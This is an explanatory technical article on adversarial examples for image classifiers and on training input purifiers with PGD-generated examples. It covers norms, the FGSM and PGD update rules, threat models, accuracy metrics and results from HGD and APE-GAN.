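# Training input purifiers on PGD adversarial examples and testing them on unseen attacks

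## Adversarial examples and input purifiers

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. Adversarial examples have been studied most in image classifiers. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, and GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time, gave the photograph a different label.

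An input purifier is a learned function that cleans an image before the classifier receives it. One way to train a purifier is on pairs of attacked and clean images, and researchers can make as many pairs as they like by attacking clean images. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeats small steps in the direction that raises the classifier's error. It is a natural choice for making these pairs because it takes little compute and is widely used, but real attackers can use other attacks.

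*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the usual formal definition of an adversarial example. A classifier gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest score. If it labels an image x correctly, another image z is an adversarial example for x when the classifier puts z in a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. The number ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and its meaning depends on how distance is measured.

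### Norms, budgets and a one-step attack

Subtracting the clean image from the attacked one gives the attacker's changes as a list of numbers, one for each pixel value. For an image with only four pixel values, the list might be (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0). A norm measures the size of the whole list as a single number.

- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.04.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05.
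- The L1 norm is the sum of the changes with their signs dropped: 0.07.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, explain L-infinity as a limit on how much each pixel can change, with no limit on how many pixels the attacker changes. L2 and L1 instead limit the combined change across all pixels, which the attacker can spread over many pixels or concentrate in a few. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these norms matches human perception exactly, and researchers use them mainly because they are easy to compute with.

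An attack that stays within the budget for one norm can far exceed the budget for another. Purifiers are usually tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. A common L-infinity budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, which lets every value move by eight brightness levels. Moving all 3,072 values by the full amount produces a change with an L2 size of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that Croce and Hein use on the same images. Conversely, a change of 0.5 to a single value stays within that L2 budget but exceeds the L-infinity budget about sixteenfold. Training a purifier only on changes within the L-infinity budget therefore leaves out such large changes to single values.

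The simplest attack that uses such a budget is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Training a network means computing how its loss, a number that is high when the answer is wrong, would change with each weight, and then adjusting the weights to bring the loss down. FGSM holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss would change with each pixel value, and adjusts the pixels to push the loss up:

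x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here J is the loss, θ the weights, y the correct label and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the image. The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel value with a nonzero gradient moves up or down by exactly ε in a single step.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, to argue that such small changes matter because their effects add up. If there are n inputs and the weights have average size m, moving every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output by ε·m·n. With 3,072 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and an ε of 8/255, the output moves by almost 1, although each pixel value moves by only about 0.031. On CIFAR-10, with a larger ε of 0.1, FGSM raised one network's error rate to 87.15%.

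It is less certain that this argument explains adversarial examples in deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind it and found that clean images and their FGSM versions lie in different linear regions of the network, with more bending along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic is still a good guide to why high-dimensional inputs are vulnerable. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed only for speed. PGD finds better attacks by taking many smaller steps instead of one.

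### Changing the classifier or cleaning its input

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a defence now known as adversarial training. They trained a network on a loss that gave equal weight to clean images and their FGSM versions, regenerating the FGSM versions as the network's weights changed. On MNIST, a handwritten digit dataset, this cut the error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the noise, so for that network at least, the direction of the perturbation mattered far more than its size.

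Unlike adversarial training, purification leaves the classifier unchanged and processes the image before classification. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) write this as h(x) = f(g(x)), where the defence g processes the image x and the classifier f labels the result. The fixed classifier f is the victim classifier, and h is the full pipeline.

A purifier can be added without retraining f, which may be large, expensive or someone else's property. Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images. Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) hope to avoid this in *FlowPure* with a purifier that maps attacked images directly to clean ones. But a purifier can damage a clean image that the classifier would have got right, and it adds time because it runs on every input. In the *FlowPure* measurements, the classifier alone took about 0.01 seconds for a batch of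 64 images, and the purifier and classifier together took 1.20 seconds.

### What the attacker knows

When a purifier is added to a classifier, an attacker may know about one and not the other. Results for the same purifier can differ greatly depending on what the experimenter assumes the attacker knows.

A preprocessor-blind attacker has full access to the victim classifier f, including its gradients, but does not know about the purifier in front of it. The resulting attack would fool f alone, but the purifier may stop it from working. A query-only attacker can send images to the full pipeline and read the labels or scores it returns, but cannot see inside either component. An adaptive white-box attacker has full access to both components and can design an attack that survives purification.

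The term "black-box" can mislead because papers define it differently. Räber and colleagues use it for an attacker who does not know that the defence exists, even if that attacker has the classifier's gradients. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, use it for an attacker who can only send queries.

Researchers disagree about which attacker deserves the most attention. Collaert and colleagues argue for the preprocessor-blind attacker, because many deployed systems use classifiers whose weights are public, so an attacker can study the classifier at leisure while having little contact with the system that runs it. They think query-only attacks are worth testing too, but note that these often need more queries than an attacker could make in practice. This reasoning is plausible, but it makes the protection depend on the attacker's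 ignorance of the preprocessor, and earlier defences give reason to worry about that. Räber and colleagues recount how one group recommended JPEG compression as a very effective way to clean attacked images, and another group then bypassed the defence entirely by writing a differentiable version of JPEG. In Räber and colleagues' own tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a standard classifier behind JPEG kept 0.24% accuracy against an adaptive attacker with a budget of 8/255.

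### Counting right answers

Standard accuracy is the share of clean images that the full pipeline labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after a specified attack with a specified budget has altered the images. If the pipeline correctly labels nine of ten clean test images, its standard accuracy is 90%. If it correctly labels seven of the same ten after a PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy against that attack is 70%.

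Many purifiers add random noise, so the same attacked image can be classified correctly on one try and incorrectly on the next. Suppose an attacker submits each of ten images three times. Six are classified correctly every time, three are classified correctly twice, and one is misclassified every time. That makes 24 correct answers in 30 submissions, an average robust accuracy of 80%. Worst-of-N accuracy counts only the images classified correctly in all N submissions, here six out of ten, or 60%. An attacker who can try again needs only one success, so worst-of-N accuracy is often the relevant figure. A deterministic purifier gives the same result each time, so the two figures are equal.

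Even without an attack, average accuracy with a randomised purifier can be much higher than the share of images classified correctly every time. Collaert and colleagues submitted every clean CIFAR-10 test image ten times to DiffPure, a purifier that adds random noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Average accuracy was 89.99%, but only 73.69% of the images were classified correctly all ten times. Without a purifier, the classifier scored 95.81% on clean images and 0.04% under PGD.

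Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because an adversarial example may exist even if an attack fails to find it. A better attack can only lower the number, sometimes by a lot. Croce and Hein re-tested 49 published deterministic models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks in which a model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one model, and more than ten percentage points lower for 13 of them. AutoAttack has since become a standard test. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) reports that the RobustBench leaderboard had AutoAttack results for more than 120 defended models.

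### The attacks that recur

Besides PGD, five attacks turn up again and again in tests of purifiers: Carlini-Wagner, and the four that make up AutoAttack.

- Carlini-Wagner (CW) minimises the size of the change plus a weighted penalty for failing to fool the classifier, and searches for the weight that gives the smallest successful change.
- APGD (Auto-PGD) is PGD with an automatic step size, which starts large, halves when progress stalls, and resumes from the best point so far.
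- Targeted APGD runs the same search towards chosen wrong classes, nine of them in AutoAttack, using a loss that stays the same if someone rescales the classifier's scores.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary) treats the border between two classes as locally flat, steps onto it, and keeps pulling back towards the original image to shrink the change.
- Square Attack needs no gradients: it tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error.

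An attack's objective affects the images it produces. FGSM, by construction, changes almost every pixel value by the maximum allowed. PGD, both forms of APGD and Square Attack search for any adversarial example within a fixed bound. Smaller changes have no advantage under this objective, so these attacks tend to use most of what the bound allows. CW and FAB search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so their images end up only just inside the wrong class.

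An adversarial image that lies just across the decision boundary is fragile. CW has a confidence setting that can push the image further across, but *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that when this is zero, any slight further change may restore the correct label. Collaert and colleagues set it to zero in their tests. Croce and Hein left FAB out when they tested randomised defences, because a small variation in the classifier would probably undo its examples. A purifier that scores well against CW or FAB may therefore have done little more than change the image slightly. Good results against attacks that use their full perturbation budget are harder to achieve and are stronger evidence that a purifier works.

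If a purifier's training images all come from PGD, run against one classifier under one norm, they have much more in common than being adversarial, because PGD made every perturbation with the same loss, the same kind of step and the same bound. A purifier could do well on these images by learning what clean photographs look like, in which case it should also remove the patches that Square Attack leaves. It could do equally well by learning to spot the traces of PGD and subtract them, in which case a different attack might get through. Accuracy on new PGD examples would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which of the two the purifier has learned.

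## Generating the PGD training examples

PGD repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and, after every step, pulls the image back inside the perturbation budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used an early version, the basic iterative method, which starts from the clean image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) starts from a random point within the budget instead, as does the PGD formula in *Torchattacks* (2020), the code library on which Collaert and colleagues based their attacks.

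### The update, step by step

Under the L-infinity norm, the attack consists of a random start and a repeated update:

x⁰ = x + u, with every entry of u drawn uniformly between −ε and ε

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xᵗ), y)) )

Here x is the clean image, y its correct label, f the victim classifier, L the loss and α the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel value that is more than ε from its clean value back to the nearest allowed value. Clipping then keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the result is a valid image. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), a study of how PGD's loss changes from step to step, applies both operations after every update. PGD also computes a new gradient at each step, because the direction that raises the loss changes as the image changes.

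For example, a pixel might have a brightness of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, with ε at 8/255 and α at 2/255. The attack may move it anywhere between 112 and 128, and the random start might put it at 123.

| Step | Sign of the gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 125 | 125 |
| 2 | + | 127 | 127 |
| 3 | + | 129 | 128 |
| 4 | − | 126 | 126 |
| 5 | + | 128 | 128 |

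The third step takes the value past the allowed range, and the projection brings it back to the edge. At the fourth step the gradient's sign flips, because the other 3,071 values in the image have also changed and raising this one no longer raises the loss. Clipping matters only for very dark or very bright pixels. For example, the budget alone would let a value of 3 fall to −5, but clipping stops it at 0.

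### From an attack to a distribution

To make a training pair, an experimenter draws a clean image and its label from the dataset, draws the attack settings, draws a random start, and runs PGD against the victim classifier. In symbols,

x_adv = A_f(x, y, u, ξ)

where ξ (xi) stands for the settings, such as the budget and the number of steps. Once these inputs are fixed, A_f is an ordinary deterministic calculation. All the randomness comes from the draws, and the source distribution is whatever distribution of images comes out at the other end. The subscript f is a reminder that the calculation uses the victim's gradients at every step. A different classifier, budget or loss would turn the same photographs into a different source distribution.

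The clean image x is the other half of the pair. Collaert and colleagues' training algorithm uses every image the attack returns, whether or not it fools the classifier, so some of the training inputs are not adversarial examples in the strict sense, particularly when the budget is tiny.

Changing the attack or its budget changes the perturbation enough for a network to tell the difference. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, attacked an ImageNet classifier with FGSM, PGD under L-infinity, PGD under L2, Square Attack and a patch attack, which changes only a confined area of the image. They ran all but the patch attack at four budgets, which made 17 combinations, and kept only the attacks that succeeded. They then trained a second network to identify the combination from the perturbation alone, and it was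 right 99.4% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Part of that task is easy, since the largest change in an L-infinity perturbation usually reveals the budget. The network also had an advantage because it received the perturbation itself, while a purifier receives only the attacked image. Nicholson and Emanuele therefore estimated the perturbation by compressing the attacked image with JPEG and subtracting the result from the uncompressed version. Accuracy was still 85.05%. A purifier could in principle pick up the same traces, so the concern that it might learn to recognise PGD is realistic.

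Souri, Khorramshahi and colleagues (2021) likewise found that they could identify the algorithm behind an adversarial example, and that algorithms differ in which parts of the image and of the network they affect (*Identification of Attack-Specific Signatures in Adversarial Examples*). The choices below therefore determine which perturbations a purifier trains on, as well as how often the attack succeeds.

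### Norm and budget

The update above is for L-infinity. Under L2, each step usually follows the gradient scaled to length α, instead of its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole perturbation if its length exceeds the limit. Pixels with large gradients then change much more than the rest. In *Adversarial Attack Attribution*, Dotter, Xie and colleagues (2021) trained a network to distinguish L2 from L-infinity versions of FGSM on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 70% to 90%, depending on the victim model, compared with 50% for guessing.

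Mądry and colleagues chose L-infinity as an established stand-in for changes people would not notice, and call broader measures of visual similarity an important direction for future work. Collaert and colleagues trained and tested their PGD purifier under L-infinity.

Kurakin and colleagues found that classifiers trained on attacked images with a fixed budget ε became robust only to that value of ε. They recommend drawing a new ε for every training example, and got their best results from a bell-shaped distribution, cut off at 0 and 16 brightness levels, in which small budgets were the most likely.

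Collaert and colleagues draw the attack budget ε uniformly between 0 and 0.05, or up to 12.75 brightness levels. They do this because the attacker's budget isn't known in advance and because a purifier also has to leave clean images alone. Budgets close to zero provide examples of images that need almost no correction. Without them, the purifier might alter such images unnecessarily. The finished purifier did not lower the classifier's accuracy on clean images, which fits this reasoning but doesn't show how a purifier trained at a single budget would have done.

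They vary only the PGD budget, ε, and keep the number of steps at 10 and the step size at 2/255. Their standard PGD test uses the same two values with ε at 8/255, so it applies one of the training attacks to new photographs.

### Number of steps and step size

A few PGD steps are enough to fool an ordinary classifier. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network in the usual way and attacked it with a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 92.7% on clean images, 27.5% after FGSM, 1.2% after 7 steps of PGD and 0.8% after 20. The extra steps made more difference against an adversarially trained network of the same design, whose accuracy fell from 47.1% after 7 steps to 43.7% after 20.

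*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a strong PGD attack may need thousands of steps to measure a classifier's robustness accurately. A purifier needs to train on images like those attackers will submit, not the worst-case images needed to measure robustness. For an undefended victim, 10 steps already produce images that fool it almost every time.

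The number of steps multiplied by the step size limits how far PGD can move a pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, the allowed range is 16 levels wide, and a value that starts at one edge may have to move all the way to the other.

| Work | Steps | Step size | Farthest travel at ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 10 | 1/255 | 10 levels |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | 7 | 2/255 | 14 levels |
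| Collaert and colleagues | 10 | 2/255 | 20 levels |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | 250 | ε/100 | 20 levels |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | 20 | ε/4 | 40 levels |

Kurakin and colleagues' attack needs less travel than the others because it starts from the clean image, at most 8 levels from either edge of the allowed range. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, the loss levelled off before the twentieth step at both budgets tested, which suggests that its 40 levels of travel are more than enough.

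Tying the step size to ε keeps the attack's behaviour similar across budgets. Collaert and colleagues use a fixed step, so their training set mixes perturbations that differ in pattern as well as in size. When ε is below 1/255, as it is for about 8% of draws, a single step is longer than the full width of the allowed range, so any step puts the pixel value on an edge. When ε is above 10/255, as it is for about 22% of draws, 10 steps are too few to cross the range, and some values end up in the interior. This variety may help the purifier, though Collaert and colleagues do not give it as a reason for their settings.

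Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) report in *WITCHcraft* that iterative attacks are highly sensitive to step size if they don't restart from several points. They therefore drew the step size at random, which gave a stronger attack than standard PGD on CIFAR-10 and MNIST without extra computation. Random step sizes would also be an easy way to make a purifier's training images more varied, although Chiang and colleagues used them to strengthen attacks.

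### Loss, target and label

PGD normally uses the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. It can also use the loss from the Carlini-Wagner attack, which compares the score of the correct class with the highest score among the wrong ones. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with both losses on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. The network kept 45.8% accuracy after 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The two attacks were about equally strong, but their perturbations may still look different.

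An untargeted attack raises the loss for the correct class, whichever wrong class results. A targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class by subtracting the signed gradient instead of adding it. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network, accuracy was 93.2% after an untargeted attack and 92.7% after a targeted one, so targeting made little difference. Untargeted PGD is simpler and matches the usual test. However, the resulting wrong classes depend on which classes the victim model tends to confuse, so cats would probably be misclassified as dogs far more often than as ships. Targeting a random class would spread the training images more evenly across the wrong classes.

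Both versions of the attack need a label. For one-step attacks, Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one, because a perturbation computed from the true label can reveal it. They did not see this problem with an iterative attack, presumably because its perturbations are less predictable, so it is a smaller concern for PGD.

### The classifier under attack

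A purifier's training images are made by attacking one victim network, but the purifier may later protect a different one. Mądry and colleagues measured how well PGD examples made on one CIFAR-10 network fool a second, independently trained network of the same design. When both networks had ordinary training, the second network's accuracy fell to 6.6%. When the examples came from an adversarially trained network instead, the ordinary network's accuracy was 71.8%. The victim's training therefore changes the perturbations that PGD finds.

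The victim's architecture also affects the attacked images. Dotter and colleagues attacked three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and trained another network to identify which one an attacked image came from. Its accuracy was 83% for L-infinity FGSM and 50% for Carlini-Wagner, compared with 33% for guessing. They did not test PGD, and the varying results suggest that the effect is weak for some attacks. Still, two victims can be vulnerable to the same attack without producing the same distribution of attacked images. The safest choice is to attack the classifier that the purifier will protect, though the purifier may then fit that classifier too closely.

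### Many starts, similar losses

A purifier's training set would need many PGD runs per photograph to be representative if the attack found very different solutions from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by restarting PGD on the same image. In 20 runs from random starting points, the loss rose in much the same way each time and levelled off after a few steps. They then ran PGD from 100,000 starting points on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers, for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

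Each run's final image was at a local maximum, where no small allowed change raises the loss further. These maxima were about as far apart as random points within the budget would be, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to one another. Halfway between two maxima, the loss was lower than at either but still well above the loss at a random point. A single image therefore has a great many different perturbations that harm the classifier about equally.

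From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find much higher losses than PGD does. A network robust to PGD would then be robust to all first-order attacks. As support, they showed that their adversarially trained networks also withstood FGSM and an attack using the Carlini-Wagner loss. But they ran the second attack with PGD's search procedure, so it differed from PGD only in the loss being maximised.

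They also note that isolated maxima with much higher losses may exist, and that their experiments suggest only that first-order methods have trouble finding them. In their own tests, using 20 restarts instead of one lowered the MNIST network's accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. Croce and Hein likewise report that most attacks benefit from random restarts, especially against adversarially trained models. These gains are compatible with tightly clustered losses, because a slightly higher loss can be enough to change the predicted label of an image close to a decision boundary.

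Even if the conjecture is right, it is less useful for training a purifier than for training a classifier. In adversarial training, PGD searches for the image within the budget on which the classifier's loss is highest. If the loss is low on that image, it is low everywhere within the budget, and no attack within the budget will succeed. A purifier is trained to reduce a different error, the difference between its correction and the one that would restore the clean image. PGD against the victim does not search for images on which that error is large, so a purifier can do well on every PGD image it is given and remain untested on most of the images within the budget. Nicholson and Emanuele's network could distinguish FGSM from PGD although both are first-order attacks, so PGD images may not resemble those of every other gradient-based method.

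Because the maxima are scattered, a new random start gives the purifier a substantially different perturbation of the same photograph, so repeated passes over the data keep adding information. Mądry and colleagues rely on this in adversarial training, where they run PGD once per image on each pass, with a new random start each time.

### What the examples cost

Every PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the victim classifier, so 10 steps take about ten times as much computation as FGSM. Collaert and colleagues timed the training on a single RTX 3090 graphics card. For each batch of 64 images, the attack took 0.60 seconds and the purifier update 0.31 seconds. Over their 300,000 training batches, that comes to about 50 hours generating examples and 26 hours updating the purifier. Carlini-Wagner examples took 5.20 seconds per batch, nearly nine times as long as PGD, even though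 they left out that attack's slow search for the best penalty weight.

Most of this computation is avoidable. Collaert and colleagues generated the examples inside the training loop for simplicity, but they point out that all of them could be computed beforehand, because they depend only on the classifier, which never changes. Precomputing doesn't work for adversarial training, because each update to the classifier makes the old examples out of date. It also doesn't work for a purifier trained on attacks against the full pipeline, where each update to the purifier has the same effect.

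At 0.60 seconds per batch, generating one attacked copy of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take about eight minutes. But each image would then have only one random start and one budget, whereas 300,000 batches amount to 384 passes over the data, each with new starts and budgets. A compromise is to store several versions of every image. Twenty versions would take under three hours to generate and still give the purifier a range of starts and budgets for each image. If the owner later replaces the victim classifier, someone has to generate new examples to match it, although Mądry and colleagues' transfer results suggest that the old ones would still fool a similar network.

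## Training a purifier to undo the perturbation

Training a purifier on pairs of attacked and clean images is ordinary supervised learning. The purifier takes in the attacked image, and training adjusts its weights to bring its output closer to the clean original. Researchers disagree about how to measure closeness. They have compared pixel values, compared the victim classifier's responses to the output and the clean image, and checked whether a second network can distinguish the output from a clean photograph. The choice matters because an output can be very close to the clean image in pixel values and still fool the classifier.

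### Matching pixels

The simplest loss compares the two images pixel by pixel. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, tried this on ImageNet with a denoiser D, which maps an attacked image x* to a cleaned image x̂. Their loss is the L1 distance between the cleaned image and the clean original x:

L = ‖x − x̂‖, where x̂ = D(x*)

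They call the result a "pixel guided denoiser" and abbreviate it to PGD, which has nothing to do with projected gradient descent.

The first of two purifier designs was an autoencoder, which squeezes the image through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. This loses fine detail, and the accuracy of the victim classifier, Inception v3, on clean images fell from 76.7% to 58.3%. The second was a U-net, which adds direct connections between the shrinking and rebuilding halves so that detail can bypass the middle. This U-net also estimates the perturbation instead of generating a whole new image, and subtracts that estimate from the input. The image therefore passes through by default, and the network only has to learn a small correction. Clean accuracy with the U-net was 75.3%.

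Liao and colleagues then attacked Inception v3 with FGSM. They also attacked a group of three networks, including Inception v3, using four steps of iterative FGSM, the early form of PGD that starts from the clean image. They call these attacks white-box but acknowledge in a footnote that "oblivious", meaning preprocessor-blind, would be the correct term.

The U-net did clearly better than the autoencoder on the measure that both networks trained on, but it was a much worse defence against these attacks. At a budget of 4 brightness levels, the U-net cut the average pixel error by about a fifth, and accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 20.0%. At 16 levels, it cut the error by more than 60%, but accuracy fell slightly, from 14.4% to 13.8%. The autoencoder's outputs were more than twice as far from the clean images as the U-net's, yet its accuracy was 51.4% at the smaller budget and 36.7% at the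 larger one.

### How a small residue grows

To find out why, Liao and colleagues measured how far the classifier's response to an altered image departs from its response to the clean one, layer by layer:

E_l = ‖f_l(x_p) − f_l(x)‖ / ‖f_l(x)‖

Here x_p is the altered image and f_l is the output of the classifier's layer l. Liao and colleagues averaged the error over 30 images attacked at the larger budget. After the U-net processed the images, the error was small at the input but grew from layer to layer. At the top of the network it was far larger than the error from random noise and close to the error from the original attack. They call this growth the error amplification effect.

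The size of the remaining error only partly explains the loss of accuracy. The U-net changed clean images by an average of 0.0150 on the paper's scale, and the classifier still got 75.3% of them right. On images attacked at the smaller budget, the remaining error was slightly lower, at 0.0140, but accuracy was only 20.0%. Since the amount of pixel error was nearly the same, the pattern of the error must account for the difference. The U-net removed part of the perturbation, but what it left presumably still pointed in the attack's direction.

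That also helps explain the result at the larger budget. The U-net left an error of 0.0164, almost as large as the full perturbation from a 4-level attack with no defense (0.0177), which cuts the classifier's accuracy to 14.5%. The autoencoder may have done better because its narrow middle layer discards fine detail from both the perturbation and the photograph, although Liao and colleagues did not test this.

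### Matching the classifier's response

Liao and colleagues' remedy was to compare the images after the classifier has processed them:

L = ‖f_l(x̂) − f_l(x)‖

During training, the denoised image and the clean original both pass through a fixed classifier. The loss is the difference between the classifier's two responses, and its gradient passes back through the classifier to update the denoiser's weights. Pixel errors that the classifier would amplify now raise the loss much more than those that barely affect its response. Liao and colleagues call the result a high-level representation guided denoiser, or HGD. It has the same U-net design as before, and only the loss is different.

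The denoiser has three versions, each trained with a different loss. The feature-guided denoiser compares the classifier's outputs for the denoised and clean images at the last convolutional layer, which is the last layer that retains spatial information. The logit-guided denoiser compares the logits, or raw class scores. Both need only pairs of clean and adversarial images. The label-guided denoiser minimises the classifier's ordinary loss on the correct label, without comparing against the clean image.

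Liao and colleagues built their training set by attacking 30,000 ImageNet images, 30 from each class, in seven ways. They ran FGSM against three networks separately and against all three together, then ran iterative FGSM with two, four and eight steps against all three together. This produced 210,000 attacked images, with budgets drawn from the whole numbers between 1 and 16. One test set used attacks from training, against known classifiers, on new images. A second used the same methods against Inception v4, a network not used in training.

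| Defence | Clean | Known classifiers, ε = 4 | Known classifiers, ε = 16 | Inception v4, ε = 4 | Inception v4, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Pixel-guided U-net | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |
| Feature-guided U-net | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Logit-guided U-net | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
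| Label-guided U-net | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |

Changing the loss to the logit-guided version raised accuracy on the known classifiers from 20.0% to 75.2% at the smaller budget. All three versions also beat ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacked images made with several other networks. Liao and colleagues trained for under 30 passes over 210,000 images, compared with about 200 passes over 1.2 million for the adversarially trained classifier.

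The label-guided version did slightly better on images attacked at the smaller budget (75.8%) than on clean ones (74.9%), even though an attack should make images harder to classify. One possible explanation is the leak that Kurakin and colleagues warned about, in which a perturbation reveals the label used to compute it. Training a denoiser directly on labels would reward it for using that information.

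HGD also changes the image in ways that don't restore the clean photograph. Liao and colleagues found that the logit-guided denoiser's outputs had more pixel-level noise than the attacked images. They plotted each denoiser's correction against the true perturbation and fitted a line. The slope was below 1 for the pixel-guided denoiser, which means it removes too little of the perturbation. The slope was above 1 for the logit-guided denoiser, and the points were widely scattered around the line. The researchers conclude that HGD removes some of the perturbation and adds helpful changes of its own, and they call it an "anti-adversarial transformer".

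Those added changes might have worked only for the classifier that guided the training. To check, Liao and colleagues put the denoiser guided by Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, a different kind of classifier. Accuracy at the larger budget rose from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% from a denoiser guided by the ResNet itself. The training images included attacks on a ResNet, however, so the case was not entirely new. In another test, they trained on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested on the other 250, and accuracy at the larger budget rose from 15.3% to 65.7%. The denoiser had evidently learned something about the perturbations that did not depend on what the photographs showed.

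### The 2017 competition

Liao and colleagues entered a feature-guided version in a competition that Google Brain ran at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. Teams submitted programs that either attacked images or classified them. As the organisers report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), they ran all 107 defences against all 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks, at L-infinity budgets of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels, and scored each defence by its average accuracy over all the attacks. The attackers did not know which classifiers they would face.

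HGD came first with a score of 0.953, ahead of 0.924 for the runner-up, and it was faster than the other leading entries. It averaged the logits of four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and two of the classifiers had undergone ensemble adversarial training. The organisers' best baseline, also an adversarially trained classifier, scored 0.773, so part of HGD's score probably came from its classifiers rather than its denoisers.

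The average also does not show the worst case. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* reports that HGD, the winning entry, had an accuracy of 11.84% against the single most effective attack. The best result on that measure was 53.58%, from the team that finished 24th. HGD did very well against most attacks by people who knew nothing about it, but attackers who did know about it later defeated it.

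### Adding a discriminator

Pixel regression also tends to produce blurred images, because when several clean images could have produced the same input, the output with the lowest squared error is close to their average. A generative adversarial network (GAN) discourages such outputs by training two networks against each other. A generator produces images, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to this contest, not to adversarial examples.

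Shen, Jin and colleagues (2017), in *APE-GAN*, used a GAN as a purifier. Their generator G receives an attacked image instead of the usual random noise, and its loss has two parts:

L = 0.7 · L_mse + 0.3 · L_adv

L_mse is the mean squared pixel error. L_adv sums 1 − log D(G(x_adv)) over the training images, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image is clean. L_adv falls as the generator's outputs become harder to distinguish from clean images. As printed, the discriminator's loss would also fall when it classifies purified images as clean, presumably a misprint, since the formula for the joint objective has the opposite sign. The discriminator tends to learn faster than the generator, so Shen and colleagues updated the generator twice in each round.

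FGSM generated all the attacked training images, with one perturbation budget per dataset. On new images attacked with FGSM, APE-GAN reduced the error rate from 96.3% to 2.8% on MNIST, from 77.8% to 26.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.9% to 40.1% on ImageNet. On clean images, it raised the error rate by 0.4 percentage points on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and by 1.1 on ImageNet.

APE-GAN's CIFAR-10 purifier was trained only at ε = 0.1 and became less effective as ε grew. Its error rate was 45.2% at 0.2, 55.9% at 0.3 and 63.4% at 0.4, while the undefended classifier's rate barely changed over the same range, from 84.7% to 87.2%. An adversarially trained classifier had a lower error rate than APE-GAN at ε = 0.1 (12.2%) but a higher one at 0.3 (73.7%).

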